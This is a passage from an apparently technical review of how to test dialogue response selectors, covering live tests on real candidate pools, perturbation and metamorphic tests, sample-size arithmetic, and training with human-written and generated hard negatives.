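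A score below chance means that the selector systematically ranked wrong replies above acceptable ones in these pools. One likely reason is that the selector relies mainly on how closely a reply is related to the context, and the search had already picked ten candidates that were all closely related to it. The most closely related of these may well be those that repeat or rephrase what someone has just said, while an acceptable reply such as "Really, why?" would score lower. The paper does not test this explanation. An easy test would be to count how many of the top-ranked wrong replies repeat part of the context.

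### Rating the top reply from the whole store

Labelling every candidate is practical only when the pool is small. In *Exploring Dense Retrieval for Dialogue Response Selection*, Lan, Cai and colleagues (2021) had each system search all the replies in the training data of RRS, a Chinese small-talk corpus. Eight annotators then rated only the reply each system ranked first, on a scale from 1 to 5. In systems with a separate selector, the search step passed 200 candidates to the selector.

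| System | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Search step alone (docTTTTTquery) | 2.12 |
| The same search, then BERT-FP, a cross-encoder | 2.80 |
| The same search, then a poly-encoder | 2.92 |
| The same search, then DR-BERT, the paper's own model | 2.96 |
| DR-BERT for both steps | 3.15 |

BERT-FP, a BERT cross-encoder with extra pre-training on dialogue, put the right reply first in 91.1% of cases on the clean Ubuntu benchmark, compared with 88.2% for the poly-encoder. When each model chose from the whole store of replies, BERT-FP was rated lower, even though it is much slower. This surprised Lan and colleagues, who checked and suggested that cross-encoders are prone to scoring some hard negatives above the right reply. Comparing each word of the reply with the context therefore does not by itself protect a cross-encoder against flawed candidates.

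However, the 0.12-point difference is small, the paper gives no margin of error, and the annotators' agreement was only moderate. It is safer to conclude that BERT-FP lost the lead it had on the clean benchmark than that the poly-encoder is better. The poly-encoder again scored higher in a smaller test on pools of ten RRS candidates from a keyword search, all labelled by people, with a P@1 of 57.8% against 56.5% for BERT-FP.

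An average rating is also a poor basis for a release decision. A system that alternated between excellent and useless replies would average 3, the same as one that always sent something bland. On Lan and colleagues' scale, a reply that contradicts the context scores 2, but one that closely repeats the context can score 3, so a system could parrot the user and still get a middling rating. The share of replies that annotators found unacceptable would be more informative.

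The two designs also require different amounts of annotation. With three annotators and 500 contexts, labelling ten candidates each takes 15,000 judgements, while rating only the top reply takes 1,500. But each new selector needs new ratings wherever it picks a different reply, whereas labels for whole pools can be reused for any selector until the search step or the store changes. Full-store rating can compare different search steps, which mattered a lot in this study, where replacing the search step raised DR-BERT's rating from 2.96 to 3.15.

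### Labelling the output of several generators

Some chatbots produce several candidate replies and use a selector to choose one. In *A Systematic Evaluation of Response Selection for Open Domain Dialogue*, Hedayatnia, Jin and colleagues (2022) studied such a system at Amazon, using conversations between Alexa users and an experimental chatbot. Its candidates came from templates and several versions of GPT-2, a language model from 2019. For each turn, annotators saw all the candidates, between five and six on average, and ticked every one that was relevant and did not contradict the chatbot's earlier replies. They labelled 1,643 conversations, which Amazon cannot release for privacy reasons.

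A BERT selector trained on these conversations with random negatives chose an acceptable reply in 48.8% of the test turns. A random pick would be right in roughly 39%, if the turns the researchers excluded had about the usual number of candidates. Training on the annotators' negatives instead raised the score to 62.8%, while automatically made or retrieved hard negatives gave only about 53%. Using all the acceptable replies as positives, instead of one per turn, raised it further from 62.8% to 65.9%. This last gain is uncertain because the 62.8% score varied by about five points between random samples of the training data.

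BERT-FP, trained on Ubuntu support conversations, scored 48.6% on the same test. Some drop was inevitable because those conversations are so different from spoken small talk. But the selector trained with random negatives on Alexa conversations did no better, so the change of subject cannot be the main problem.

These scores leave out the turns in which no candidate was acceptable, which made up 309 of about 1,730 test turns and 8,871 of about 16,900 training turns. Hedayatnia and colleagues dropped these turns because they assumed that the selector must always choose something. Such a selector would have given the user a wrong reply in every one. Counting them as failures would lower the best selector's score from 65.9% to about 54% on the test conversations, and to about 31% if such turns were as common as in the training data. The paper does not explain why they are so much more common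 in the training data.

One of the remaining errors shows how a damaged context can mislead a selector. The speech recogniser cut a user's request off after "tell me about", and the selector picked a reply offering film ratings and reviews, even though another candidate would have asked the user to repeat the request.

Four tests now allow a comparison between a BERT selector and a random pick. In each case the selector's training used random negatives:

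| Test | Source of the candidates | Selector's P@1 | Random pick |
|---|---|---|---|
| Douban | Keyword search | about 45% | about 18% |
| RRS, pools of ten | Keyword search, plus the recorded reply | 45% | 12% |
| Alexa conversations | Templates and language models | 49% | about 39% |
| Kakao live test | Bi-encoder search | 36% | 44% |

Selectors trained on random negatives clearly beat a random pick on every test except Kakao. Their advantage was largest where a keyword search supplied the candidates. A keyword search probably returns many irrelevant replies that merely share a word with the context, and such a selector can reject these. A neural search or a language model supplies fewer of them. The comparison is rough, because the four tests differ in language and labelling rules, and the RRS figures exclude more than half of the original contexts, mostly because they had too few wrong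 replies. Still, it suggests that an old selector can add little, or even do harm, when the search step improves.

### The nearest recent tests

Nobody appears to have repeated the Kakao live test with selectors from 2025 or 2026. The closest recent work is on semantic caches. In *Closing the Operational Gap in Semantic Caching*, Baral, Ralev and colleagues (2026) used a cache's own search to retrieve 50 candidates for each of 74,265 queries, then had ten models rerank them.

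They compared two measures. The offline measure shows how well a model's scores separate matching pairs of questions from non-matching ones. The deployment measure is the average share of served answers that are correct as the cache goes from answering very few queries to answering all of them. A perfect model would score about 0.81 on it, because only 45% of the queries have a match.

| Model | Offline | Deployment |
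|---|---|---|
| Cross-encoder trained to label pairs right or wrong | 0.816 | 0.290 |
| ColBERTv2.0, which compares the texts word by word | 0.515 | 0.403 |
| The best search model, with no re-sorting | 0.833 | 0.445 |

ColBERTv2.0 had the lowest offline score of the ten re-sorting models but the highest average deployment score. None of the ten improved on the best search model used alone. A team that added the cross-encoder because of its offline score would have made the cache slower and less accurate.

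This is good evidence for testing a selector on the candidates it will get in use, but weaker evidence about flawed candidates. The cache serves a stored answer when the model's score is above a cutoff. Baral and colleagues attribute the avoidable part of the loss to where a model's scores fall relative to that cutoff, and this depends mainly on the training objective. Their deployment measure also accepts only the one recorded match, so it counts any other stored question with the same meaning as an error.

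Larger and newer models are also vulnerable to text that is on topic but wrong. *Lost in the Noise* (2026) found that reasoning models became less accurate as irrelevant material became more similar to the question.

### How to run a live test

A team can run a live test with its own logs and a few annotators:

1. Draw contexts at random from recent logs, and keep those conversations out of the training data. With 500 contexts, the margin of error on P@1 is about four percentage points either way.
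2. Run the search step exactly as it runs in production, with the same store and filters, and save every pool.
3. Have at least two people, and preferably three, label every candidate as acceptable or not after reading the whole context. Ask them to note the type of fault too.
4. Count the pools that contain no acceptable reply, and keep them in the results.
5. Report P@1 beside the random-pick rate and beside the score of the search step's own first choice.

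In the second step, adding a right reply to any pool that lacks one isolates the selector's ranking ability but hides the failures of the search step. Document-search benchmarks often do something similar. *HAKARI-Bench* (2026), for example, guarantees at least one relevant document in every pool. *Probabilistic Relevance Decisions for Semantic Retrieval* (2026) handles this better by running one test with guaranteed right answers and another on the full collection, and reporting them separately.

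Labelling every candidate matters because many replies that a dataset marks as wrong are acceptable. *Learning a Matching Model with Co-teaching for Multi-turn Response Selection* (2019) reports a test on the E-commerce corpus in which three Taobao users judged all ten candidates for each context. On average, 2.5 candidates per context were acceptable, while the original data marks only one as correct. A reply picked at random is therefore acceptable 25% of the time, rather than the 10% implied by the original labels.

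The problem gets worse as search improves. Kochergin and Konovalov (2026), in *Better Retrievers, Worse Labels*, examined cases in which a search had found none of the passages marked as containing the answer. The results contained the answer anyway in 28% of these cases with the weakest of four search methods, and in 72% with the strongest. With the second-strongest method, the answer in 41% of these cases came from a passage that the dataset lists as a hard negative for the same question. A selector may therefore be marked wrong for choosing good replies that a new search step finds, if the labels were made for an old one.

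The annotators should not know what the system chose. In *Unjamming Deferrals* (2026), a study of an assistant that answers students' questions about university policy, three annotators saw all ten stored passages in a fixed order, without scores or ranks. A language model can do some of the labelling if people check a sample. As a control, Kochergin and Konovalov also gave their model judges passages from unrelated conversations. One model with 14 billion parameters accepted none of 858 such sets of passages, but a model with 3 billion accepted 31%. Mixing in random replies is an easy way to catch a judge that is too lenient.

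The random-pick rate is easy to calculate from the labels. If pool i has nᵢ candidates, of which aᵢ are acceptable, the rate over N pools is

$$\text{random-pick rate} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{a_i}{n_i}$$

Ohnaka and colleagues and *Unjamming Deferrals* both report a chance rate beside their results, which makes the results easier to judge. In *Unjamming Deferrals*, the assistant's search placed a right passage among its top six in 88.9% of cases, but a random order would do so in 73.2%. Its first choice was right in 66.7% of cases, against 16.7% for a random order, which is much better evidence that the search works.

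Suppose that a team tests 500 contexts. In 100 of them, the search finds no acceptable reply, and in the other 400, three of the ten candidates are acceptable on average. The selector sends an acceptable reply 260 times:

| Measure | All 500 contexts | The 400 with an acceptable reply |
|---|---|---|
| Selector's P@1 | 52% | 65% |
| Random pick | 24% | 30% |
| Best possible | 80% | 100% |

The 65% figure measures the selector alone, while 52% is what users would experience if the chatbot always sent its top candidate. Of the 240 wrong replies, 100 result from the search step or gaps in the store, so better ranking by the selector could not prevent them. The other 140 are the selector's errors, and the annotators' notes on the type of fault show which of them to work on first.

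## Building a perturbation test

A perturbation test changes one thing and keeps the rest fixed, which makes it easier to find out why a selector chose the wrong reply. Suppose a user has just complained about a delay, and the selector scores "your train was not late" above "your train was late". The two replies differ only by "not", so the fault must lie in how the selector handles that word. A live test shows how often the selector sends a wrong reply but seldom shows why, because the candidates usually differ in topic, length and wording all at once.

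### The procedure

1. Choose the edits from the logs. List the typos, abbreviations and rewordings that users produce, and the faults that annotators noted in the live test. A team without logs could start from the seven Kakao error types.
2. Apply the edits to real dialogues. Draw contexts at random from conversations kept out of training, and use replies that annotators have already accepted. Make one edit at a time and keep the original beside it.
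3. Ask two or three people to check every edited item. They should read the whole conversation and judge whether the reply is acceptable, without knowing what the edit was meant to do. Discard the items where the edit did not have its intended effect, and record how many each edit type lost.
4. Score the original and the edited version with the same selector.
5. Report each edit type separately, with its number of items and margin of error.

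The pass rule in the fourth step depends on the edit. Suppose a meaning-breaking edit turns a right reply r into r̃. The selector passes if it scores the original higher in the unchanged context c:

$$s(c, r) > s(c, \tilde{r})$$

If a meaning-preserving edit turns the context c into c̃, the selector passes if the right reply still outranks every wrong candidate w in the pool:

$$s(\tilde{c}, r) > s(\tilde{c}, w) \quad \text{for every } w$$

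Both rules compare scores within one context. A typo that lowers every candidate's score by the same amount does no harm, because the order stays the same. A team should also record whether the selector was right before the edit, since otherwise it will attribute existing mistakes to the edit.

Meaning-breaking edits to the context need more preparation. If a user's "I want to cancel" becomes "I don't want to cancel", the old reply is wrong, and the selector cannot pass unless the pool contains another reply that fits the new message.

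### One dialogue, five edits

A passenger writes, "My train was two hours late yesterday." The chatbot asks whether they still have the ticket, and they answer, "Yes. Can I get my money back?" The right reply is "Yes, you can claim a refund because your train was late." A hypothetical selector scores this reply 0.82 and the highest-scoring wrong candidate, "Yes, you can show your ticket on your phone," 0.75.

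| Edit | New text | Scores after the edit | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typo in the last message (meaning-preserving) | "Can I get my mony back?" | Right reply 0.80, wrong candidate 0.75 | Pass |
| Rewording of the first message (meaning-preserving) | "My train got in two hours behind schedule yesterday." | Right reply 0.71, wrong candidate 0.74 | Fail |
| Negation in the reply (meaning-breaking) | "Yes, you can claim a refund because your train was not late." | Original 0.82, edited 0.84 | Fail |
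| Tense in the reply (meaning-breaking) | "Yes, you can claim a refund because your train will be late." | Original 0.82, edited 0.79 | Pass |
| Speaker in the reply (meaning-breaking) | "Yes, I can claim a refund because my train was late." | Original 0.82, edited 0.66 | Pass |

The rewording removes "late", a word that the first message shared with the right reply. Rewordings like this are more revealing than ones that keep the shared words, because the model can't use those words to find the reply.

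The position of the negation also matters. "No, you cannot claim a refund" reverses the original reply but is still a natural answer to the passenger's question. It is wrong only because of the railway's refund rules, which the selector is not given. Annotators who read just the conversation would accept the reply, so the test should exclude the item. It is easy to include such edits by mistake, and they make a selector look worse than it is. "Your train was not late" avoids the problem because it contradicts what the passenger said.

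The same edit can also belong to different groups depending on whether it is made to the user's message or the reply. A wrong tense is usually harmless in the message but may make a reply unacceptable.

### Edits to the candidates

Sinha, Parthasarathi and colleagues (2020), in *Learning an Unreferenced Metric for Online Dialogue Evaluation*, tested how well a model detects damage to the words of a reply. Their model, MAUDE, rates replies from generative chatbots, but like a selector, it scores each reply against the context, from 0 to 1. They compared it with three other scorers, two built on older recurrent networks (RUBER and InferSent) and one on a small version of BERT (DistilBERT-NLI).

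All four had the same training on PersonaChat, a set of conversations between people playing assigned characters. The negatives included replies from other conversations, and recorded replies with some words dropped, reordered or repeated. The table shows how far the average score fell below that of the recorded reply:

| Scorer | Recorded reply's score | Words dropped | Words reordered | Words repeated | Random reply | Paraphrase |
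|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RUBER | 0.432 | 0.342 | 0.392 | 0.432 | 0.152 | 0.249 |
| InferSent | 0.462 | 0.367 | 0.409 | 0.461 | 0.209 | 0.278 |
| DistilBERT-NLI | 0.824 | 0.261 | 0.671 | 0.782 | 0.147 | 0.024 |
| MAUDE | 0.909 | 0.300 | 0.726 | 0.872 | 0.287 | 0.070 |

The fall should be large everywhere except in the last column, where the reply is a machine-made paraphrase of the recorded one.

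Of the three word edits, dropping words lowered the score least for all four scorers. The paper doesn't discuss why, but there are two likely reasons. First, repeating a word, as in "I have have two dogs", creates a pattern that hardly ever occurs in normal text, and a model can learn to spot it without understanding the reply. Dropping a word creates no such pattern. Second, some of the shortened replies were probably still acceptable, since "Have two dogs" is a normal thing to type in a chat, though nobody checked which ones were. The spread of MAUDE's scores fits the second explanation. Its scores for replies with dropped words averaged 0.609, with a standard deviation of 0.401. The largest standard deviation possible with that average is 0.488, so many of these replies must have scored close to 1 and many others close to 0.

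The differences in score are hard to compare between scorers. RUBER gives the recorded reply only 0.432, so its score cannot fall by more than that. Dropping words lowered RUBER's score by 79% and MAUDE's by only 33%, although the absolute falls are similar. For a selector, the share of pairs ranked in the right order would be more useful than either the absolute or the percentage fall.

The paraphrases revealed a different fault in RUBER and InferSent, which lowered the score more for a paraphrase of the right reply than for a random reply. A test with only meaning-breaking edits would have missed this and made both scorers look quite good at detecting damaged text.

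Sinha and colleagues also trained the four scorers without the word edits, using only whole replies as negatives. This is closer to how most selectors learn, and the results are much worse:

| Scorer | Words dropped | Words reordered | Words repeated |
|---|---|---|---|
| RUBER | 0.109 | −0.029 | 0.188 |
| InferSent | 0.158 | −0.016 | 0.312 |
| DistilBERT-NLI | −0.056 | 0.061 | 0.089 |
| MAUDE | 0.059 | 0.209 | 0.349 |

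A negative number means that the damaged reply scored higher than the original on average. DistilBERT-NLI gave higher scores to replies with missing words, and both recurrent models gave slightly higher scores to shuffled ones. The good results in the first table therefore depend on the scorers having been trained on the same edits. A team that plans to train on edited replies should reserve some edit types for the test.

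Other trained scorers have similar weaknesses. *Re-evaluating ADEM* (2019) found that reversing the order of a reply's words could confuse ADEM, a model trained to imitate human ratings of dialogue replies. Researchers have since run perturbation tests on the reward models used to train language models.

### Over-sensitivity and over-stability

A model is *over-sensitive* if a meaning-preserving edit changes its output, and *over-stable* if a meaning-breaking edit leaves its output the same. In *Adversarial Over-Sensitivity and Over-Stability Strategies for Dialogue Models*, Niu and Bansal (2018) edited the context to test for both faults in two generative models trained on Ubuntu conversations, VHRED and Reranking-RL. They scored the generated replies using F1, from 0 to 100, which is higher when a reply contains more of the technical verbs or nouns in the recorded reply and fewer others.

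| Edit to the context | VHRED, verbs | VHRED, nouns | Reranking-RL, verbs | Reranking-RL, nouns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.94 | 3.52 | 5.67 | 3.73 |
| Neighbouring words swapped | 6.10 | 3.42 | 5.49 | 3.56 |
| Common words dropped | 5.49 | 3.44 | 5.51 | 4.09 |
| Words replaced by synonyms | 5.38 | 3.18 | 5.28 | 3.07 |
| Whole utterances paraphrased | 4.25 | 2.48 | 4.47 | 2.63 |
| Grammar errors added | 5.60 | 3.09 | 5.33 | 3.25 |
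| Negation added | 6.06 | 3.42 | 5.61 | 3.79 |
| Word replaced by its opposite | 5.85 | 3.56 | 5.68 | 3.70 |

Paraphrasing whole utterances did the most harm, cutting the verb score by 28% for VHRED and 21% for Reranking-RL. Part of that drop may be due to poor paraphrases. A neural model wrote them, and people rated the quality of 100 of them at an average of only 3.26 on a five-point scale. Niu and Bansal say the paraphrases sometimes lost information, so the largest sign of over-sensitivity comes from the edit least certain to have preserved the meaning.

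They were more careful in choosing which words to drop. They never removed "not", pronouns, verbs or question words such as "who", because a sentence usually becomes confusing without them.

The last two edits should have changed the replies, but neither changed the F1 scores by a statistically significant amount. Niu and Bansal conclude that the models ignored the change of meaning. That may be too strong, because with F1 scores around 5, a completely different reply could match just as few of the recorded words. They also measured how similar the replies were before and after each edit, where 1 means no difference. For VHRED, the similarity was 0.69 after adding a negation and 0.71 after swapping neighbouring words. For Reranking-RL, it was 0.81 and 0.86. Adding a negation, which reverses the meaning, changed the replies about as much as a harmless word swap, which suggests that the models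 hardly distinguished the two.

Over-stability can look like robustness. Niu and Bansal tried the same edits on DynoNet, a system in which two chatbots each have a private list and talk until they find the one entry on both lists. None of the edits hurt its performance. When they replaced every word of the messages with random words, the chatbots still succeeded 82% of the time, compared with 94% normally. When they kept the names of the entries and randomised only the other words, the chatbots succeeded 95% of the time. DynoNet was unaffected by typos and negations because it used almost nothing in the messages except the names.

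This control, which replaces the whole context with random words, is worth copying. If a selector often makes the same choice after that change, passing a test with milder edits doesn't show that it is robust.

### Comparing choices before and after an edit

Most of these tests need a reply that people have labelled as right. *Metamorphic testing*, a method from software engineering, does not need this label because it checks how two outputs relate to each other. If an edit preserves the meaning, the selector should choose the same reply before and after it. The *violation rate* is the share of cases in which the choice changes.

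Chen, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Persona-centric Metamorphic Relation guided Robustness Evaluation for Multi-turn Dialogue Modelling*, tested seven selectors this way on PersonaChat. Besides the context, each selector saw a *persona*, a few sentences describing the speaker whose reply it had to choose. The table gives the lowest and highest violation rates among the seven:

| Edit | Lowest | Highest |
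|---|---|---|
| Persona replaced by a reworded version | 20.2% | 33.6% |
| Persona replaced by the other speaker's | 38.3% | 48.4% |
| Two letters swapped in every word of the persona | 34.2% | 41.0% |
| Two letters swapped in every word of the latest message | 33.2% | 43.4% |
| Letters swapped in both | 68.6% | 79.0% |

The violation rates are high, but several of the edits change the meaning as well as the wording. In the paper's example of a reworded persona, "My favorite color is purple" becomes "I love grapes", and a speaker who loves the series *One Tree Hill* becomes someone who is "very into cinema". The recorded reply mentions watching that series, so a selector has less reason to choose it once the persona no longer mentions the show. Some of the counted violations may therefore be sensible decisions. The objection is stronger for the second edit, which gives the speaker somebody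 else's job and hobbies. A metamorphic test doesn't need labelled replies, but people still have to check that the edits preserved the meaning.

The letter swaps barely preserve the meaning, turning "I am afraid of heights" into "I ma afarid fo heihgts". Chen and colleagues call this an extreme case, and few users misspell every word. The rates are still useful for comparing damage to one source of information with damage to both. Damaging the persona or the latest message alone changed about a third to two-fifths of the selectors' choices, while damaging both changed more than two-thirds.

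A violation rate is also not a loss of accuracy, because it counts every change of choice. Suppose that an edit changes the selector's choice in 220 of 1,000 cases:

| Change | Cases |
|---|---|
| Right reply to wrong reply | 120 |
| Wrong reply to right reply | 60 |
| Wrong reply to a different wrong reply | 40 |

The violation rate is 22%, but accuracy falls by only six percentage points because the 60 repaired choices cancel half of the 120 new errors. Chen and colleagues also found that accuracy fell much less than the violation rates would suggest. Conversely, a selector that always chose the same wrong reply would have a violation rate of zero.

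The method is therefore best for finding cases for people to review. A team could apply realistic typos to 5,000 unlabelled messages from its logs. If the typos changed the selected reply for 5% of the messages, annotators would have to compare only 250 pairs of replies.

### Searching for the most damaging edits

The edits so far follow fixed rules, and the results show their average effect. An attack instead looks for edits that make the model fail. In *Evaluating and Enhancing the Robustness of Retrieval-Based Dialogue Systems with Adversarial Examples*, Li, Tao and colleagues (2019) attacked three selectors on Ubuntu with a *black-box* method, which works without knowing a model's inner workings. The attacks reduced recall by 38.3, 45.0 and 31.5.

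The abstract gives no unit for these figures, so they could be percentage points or percentages of the original score. For a selector with an R10@1 of 75%, which was typical at the time, the attacks would reduce the score to between 30% and 44% if the figures are points, or to between 41% and 51% if they are percentages. Either way, the selector would choose wrongly in about half of the cases or more.

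Such results matter most when users have a reason to trick the chatbot, for example into sending a reply that promises a refund. They are a poor guide to ordinary use, because ordinary users do not search for the most damaging wording. Xue, Yuan and colleagues (2020), in *DPAEG*, automate this search for question-answering bots. They generate test questions without access to the model, and note that even a slight typo may keep the user from getting the right answer.

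### Typos and the search step

A typo in the user's message affects the search before it affects the selector. Each edit to the context is therefore worth testing twice, with the original candidate pool to isolate the selector and with a new search to show what a user would experience.

In *Investigating the Robustness of Retrieval-Augmented Generation at the Query Level*, Perçin, Su and colleagues (2025) show how much the search method matters when a language model answers questions from retrieved documents. They misspelt 10% or 25% of the words in each question by replacing letters with their neighbours on the keyboard. They also had GPT-4o rewrite the questions in a more formal tone, make them vaguer or add unnecessary detail.

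Typos hurt neural search more than keyword search, while padding hurt keyword search more. A formal tone made the least difference to both. Misspelling 25% of the words gave the worst results in most combinations of search method and question set, but padding was even worse for keyword search on biomedical questions.

These patterns make sense, although the study doesn't test the reasons for them. A keyword search fails to match the misspelt word but can still match the others. In a neural search, an unfamiliar string of letters can shift the vector for the whole question. With padding, every extra word gives the keyword search another chance to match an irrelevant document, while the neural search's vector may still reflect the question's main subject.

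The language models mostly handled the lighter typos when they had the right documents. On a set of real Google questions, changes in final answer quality after heavy typos had a correlation of 0.40 with changes in search quality, and only 0.03 with changes in the model's answers when it had the right documents. A correlation of 0.40 is moderate, but it suggests that a team worried about typos should look at the search step first.

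In *RAFT*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) built a system at Microsoft that finds past support cases similar to a new one. Given only a customer's opening message, it found a matching case 84.2% of the time, compared with 67.3% for ordinary retrieval. It also lost less accuracy than ordinary retrieval when they added typos or off-topic text to the queries or deleted parts of them.

Query length may explain why the same kind of noise can be serious in one system and minor in another. "When does the cannes film festival take place", an example from Perçin and colleagues, has eight words, so a single typo affects an eighth of it. If the typo is in "cannes", the query loses its most distinctive word. In one of the support cases, the customer's opening message mentions the setting "logonHours" four times, so misspelling it once leaves three correct copies. Repetition doesn't protect against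 off-topic text in the same way, because that text adds its own distinctive words and can pull the search towards the wrong cases. Neither study varied query length on its own, so this explanation is a guess, but a team can check it by reporting results separately for short and long messages.

One common remedy is to correct the spelling before the search. The software compares each word with a dictionary, finds known words that differ by one or two letters, and substitutes the most likely one. This leaves the search and the selector unchanged, but Perçin and colleagues point out that it takes extra computation and may be wrong about specialist terms such as "agentic", which many spelling checkers still flag as a mistake.

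Spelling correction is particularly risky for short words in a chatbot. "Nto" is one edit away from "not", "to" and "into", and a corrector that picks "to" deletes a negation. It also misses "now" typed for "not", because both are real words. Building the dictionary from the chatbot's own logs and stored replies would protect product names. The perturbation test should run with the corrector on and include some correctly spelt product names to check that the corrector leaves them unchanged.

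### How many pairs to test

If a selector passes a share p of n independent pairs, the 95% margin of error is approximately

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

With 400 pairs and a pass rate of 80%, the margin is 1.96 × 0.02, or about four percentage points either way. The same 400 pairs give much less certainty about each edit type. Here are possible results for a test with 80 pairs of each:

| Edit type | Passed | Pass rate | Margin of error |
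|---|---|---|---|
| Typo | 79 of 80 | 99% | (too close to 100% for the formula) |
| Rewording | 77 of 80 | 96% | (too close to 100% for the formula) |
| Speaker | 72 of 80 | 90% | 7 points |
| Tense | 59 of 80 | 74% | 10 points |
| Negation | 33 of 80 | 41% | 11 points |
| All | 320 of 400 | 80% | 4 points |

The selector scores 80% overall but fails most of the negation pairs. The overall score also depends on the mix of edits, so a team could raise it to 90% or more just by adding typos. Meaning-preserving and meaning-breaking edits need separate averages, because a selector that ignores every small change will pass nearly all the typos.

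When a selector passes every pair, the formula gives a margin of zero, which is too small. As a rule of thumb, a selector with no failures in n pairs could still have a true failure rate of about 3/n. Passing all 80 negation pairs would therefore not rule out a failure rate of nearly 4%.

Pairs from the same dialogue are not fully independent. Five edits to one conversation about a late train share its topic and right reply, so they provide less information than five edits to different conversations. The usual solution is to resample whole dialogues when estimating the margin. Zhang and colleagues similarly resampled their support cases in groups that shared a root cause.

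Two selectors should be tested on the same pairs, so that the comparison depends only on the pairs where they disagree. Suppose one passes 84% of 400 pairs and the other 80%. If the better selector alone passes 26 pairs and the other alone passes 10, the margin of error on the four-point difference is about three points, so the difference is probably real. If those counts are instead 66 and 50, the margin is about five points, and the difference could easily be due to chance.

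### Whether the tests are too artificial

A reasonable objection to perturbation tests is that their text is unrealistic. Users don't swap two letters in every word, and a company would not approve a reply such as "I have have two dogs". Such edits can also reward the wrong skill, since a selector might reject a reply with an odd repeated word but still accept a fluent one that contradicts the user.

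This is a good argument against some edits, most of which the procedure excludes by starting from the logs, but it is less convincing against the method. Han and colleagues found that the frequent errors of a working service included replies with reversed negations, wrong tenses and confused speakers. The replies were fluent, and each was probably acceptable in some other conversation. Editing a reply reproduces these faults under controlled conditions, so a team can tell whether a reversed negation caused the error or just happened to be present.

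The objection does apply to anyone who treats a failure rate on edited text as a forecast. To estimate the effect on users, a team also has to know how often each situation occurs. If 15% of messages contain a typo, and realistic typos turn a right choice into a wrong one 4% of the time, typos would cause a wrong reply in about 0.6% of turns. Similarly, the harm done by a selector that fails 59% of negation pairs depends on how often the search returns a reply with the wrong negation. The team can measure this in the candidate pools saved for the live test.

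## Training a selector to reject flawed candidates

Training a selector on random negatives does little to teach it what makes an on-topic reply wrong. Researchers have tried adding flawed candidates to the training data as hard negatives, training on auxiliary tasks in which the selector puts utterances in order, and debiasing, which changes the loss so that counting shared words helps the selector less. All three methods raise scores on adversarial tests, but the gains on live candidates are smaller and less certain. Hard negatives can also teach a selector to reject good replies.

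### Flawed replies written by people

The most direct way to get hard negatives is to have people write them. Sai, Mohankumar and colleagues (2020) did this in *Improving Dialog Evaluation with a Multi-reference Adversarial Dataset and Large Scale Pretraining*, which introduced DailyDialog++, a dataset built from everyday English conversations. Annotators wrote replies that did not fit the context but used words from it, or related words such as synonyms and opposites. Two other annotators then removed or rewrote any reply that was acceptable or borderline, and another person made a final check. The dataset has five flawed replies and five good ones for each of 11,429 contexts.

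In one conversation, a speaker says that 30 push-ups a minute is a piece of cake, and his friend doubts it. "Watch me do it" is a good reply, but "Push up the window and look out for a minute" is flawed.

Many of these flawed replies borrow words but change the subject, so they are probably easier to reject than a reply that reverses what the user said. They also average 13.8 words, compared with 10.1 for the good replies, so a selector trained on them could learn to use length as a shortcut and score longer replies lower.

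### Generating hard negatives automatically

Writing flawed replies by hand is slow and expensive. Gupta, Tsvetkov and Bigham (2021), in *Synthesizing Adversarial Negative Responses for Robust Response Ranking and Evaluation*, set out to generate them. They began by sorting the errors in the output of retrieval and generative models, and in the human-written flawed replies, into seven categories:

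| Error | Situation | Wrong reply |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong person or thing | A speaker is happy that the other is doing okay | "My friend is always happy." |
| Wrong time | A speaker asks about plans for Monday | An account of what happened yesterday |
| Contradictory or extra detail | A disappointed guest is asked about their stay | "I enjoyed the concert a lot." |
| Wrong speaker | An interviewer asks what salary the candidate expects | An offer to pay extra for overtime |
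| Does not address the message | A waiter asks what the diner would like | "I know very well how to make noodles" |
| Wrong kind of response | A speaker can't find the paper clips | "Ok, great work." |
| Poor language | A customer asks about mixed drinks | A garbled sentence about an order |

Poor language was common only in generative models, so the other six faults matter most for a store of replies written by people. Several of them, including wrong tenses, confused speakers and contradictions, match errors in the Kakao service logs, so they are not unique to Korean.

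Gupta and colleagues then generated replies with such errors in two ways. *Mask-and-fill* damages an existing text:

1. Take a text related to the context, which can be the right reply, an earlier utterance or a reply found by keyword search.
2. Blank out at least two stretches of it.
3. Fill the blanks with a version of GPT-2, but show the model a random conversation instead of the real one.
4. Discard results that are too close to the original, and keep the most fluent of the rest.

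A reply about enjoying a hotel stay might become one about enjoying "the marriage". The third step also avoids restoring the original words and makes closely related words 100 times less likely, because a synonym could leave the reply acceptable.

The *keyword-guided* method generates a new reply by giving a GPT-2 model keywords from the real context and the text of a random conversation. For a context with a question about how long it took to get a license, the model produced "We will bring our license and documents." In the better version, the program replaces about half of the keywords with related words, such as "holidays" for "christmas", so the reply is on the same topic as the context but doesn't always repeat its words.

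They trained BERT on five random and five harder negatives per context, and tested whether it could tell good replies from wrong ones:

| Harder negatives used in training | Accuracy, adversarial test | Accuracy, random test |
|---|---|---|
| None (random only) | 77.8% | 89.3% |
| Token substitution | 77.2% | 88.6% |
| Keyword search (BM25) | 84.4% | 87.7% |
| Keyword-guided generation | 87.0% | 89.3% |
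| Mask-and-fill | 87.5% | 88.3% |
| Written by people | 91.2% | 88.0% |

Accuracy is more reliable here than the ranking scores from the same experiment. For BERT and ELECTRA, the published reciprocal rank is lower than R@1, which is impossible, so the two columns are probably swapped.

Mask-and-fill negatives achieved about 70% of the gain from human-written negatives, which have an unfair advantage because the same kind of annotators wrote the test. Negatives found by plain keyword search achieved about half the gain from human-written ones without a generative model, but they lowered performance on the random test the most.

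Token substitution alters a correct reply by swapping pronouns, names and numbers, adding negations and inserting noise. It did not help on this test, probably because few of the flawed replies in DailyDialog++ are altered copies of a correct reply. This result is therefore not a good reason to reject the method for a selector that struggles with negation.

### Negatives written by a large language model

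Lee, Park and colleagues (2022), in *PNEG*, gave the job to GPT-3, a large language model from 2020. Their prompt contains an instruction, a few contexts with human-written flawed replies from DailyDialog++, and a new context. GPT-3 continues the pattern by writing several flawed replies for the new context. The table shows how often BERT then ranked the right reply first among six:

| Harder negatives used in training | Adversarial test | Random test |
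|---|---|---|
| None (random only) | 67.4% | 86.5% |
| Mask-and-fill | 85.6% | 86.9% |
| Keyword search (BM25) | 85.7% | 84.5% |
| Written by GPT-3 | 93.7% | 86.7% |
| Written by people | 95.4% | 87.0% |

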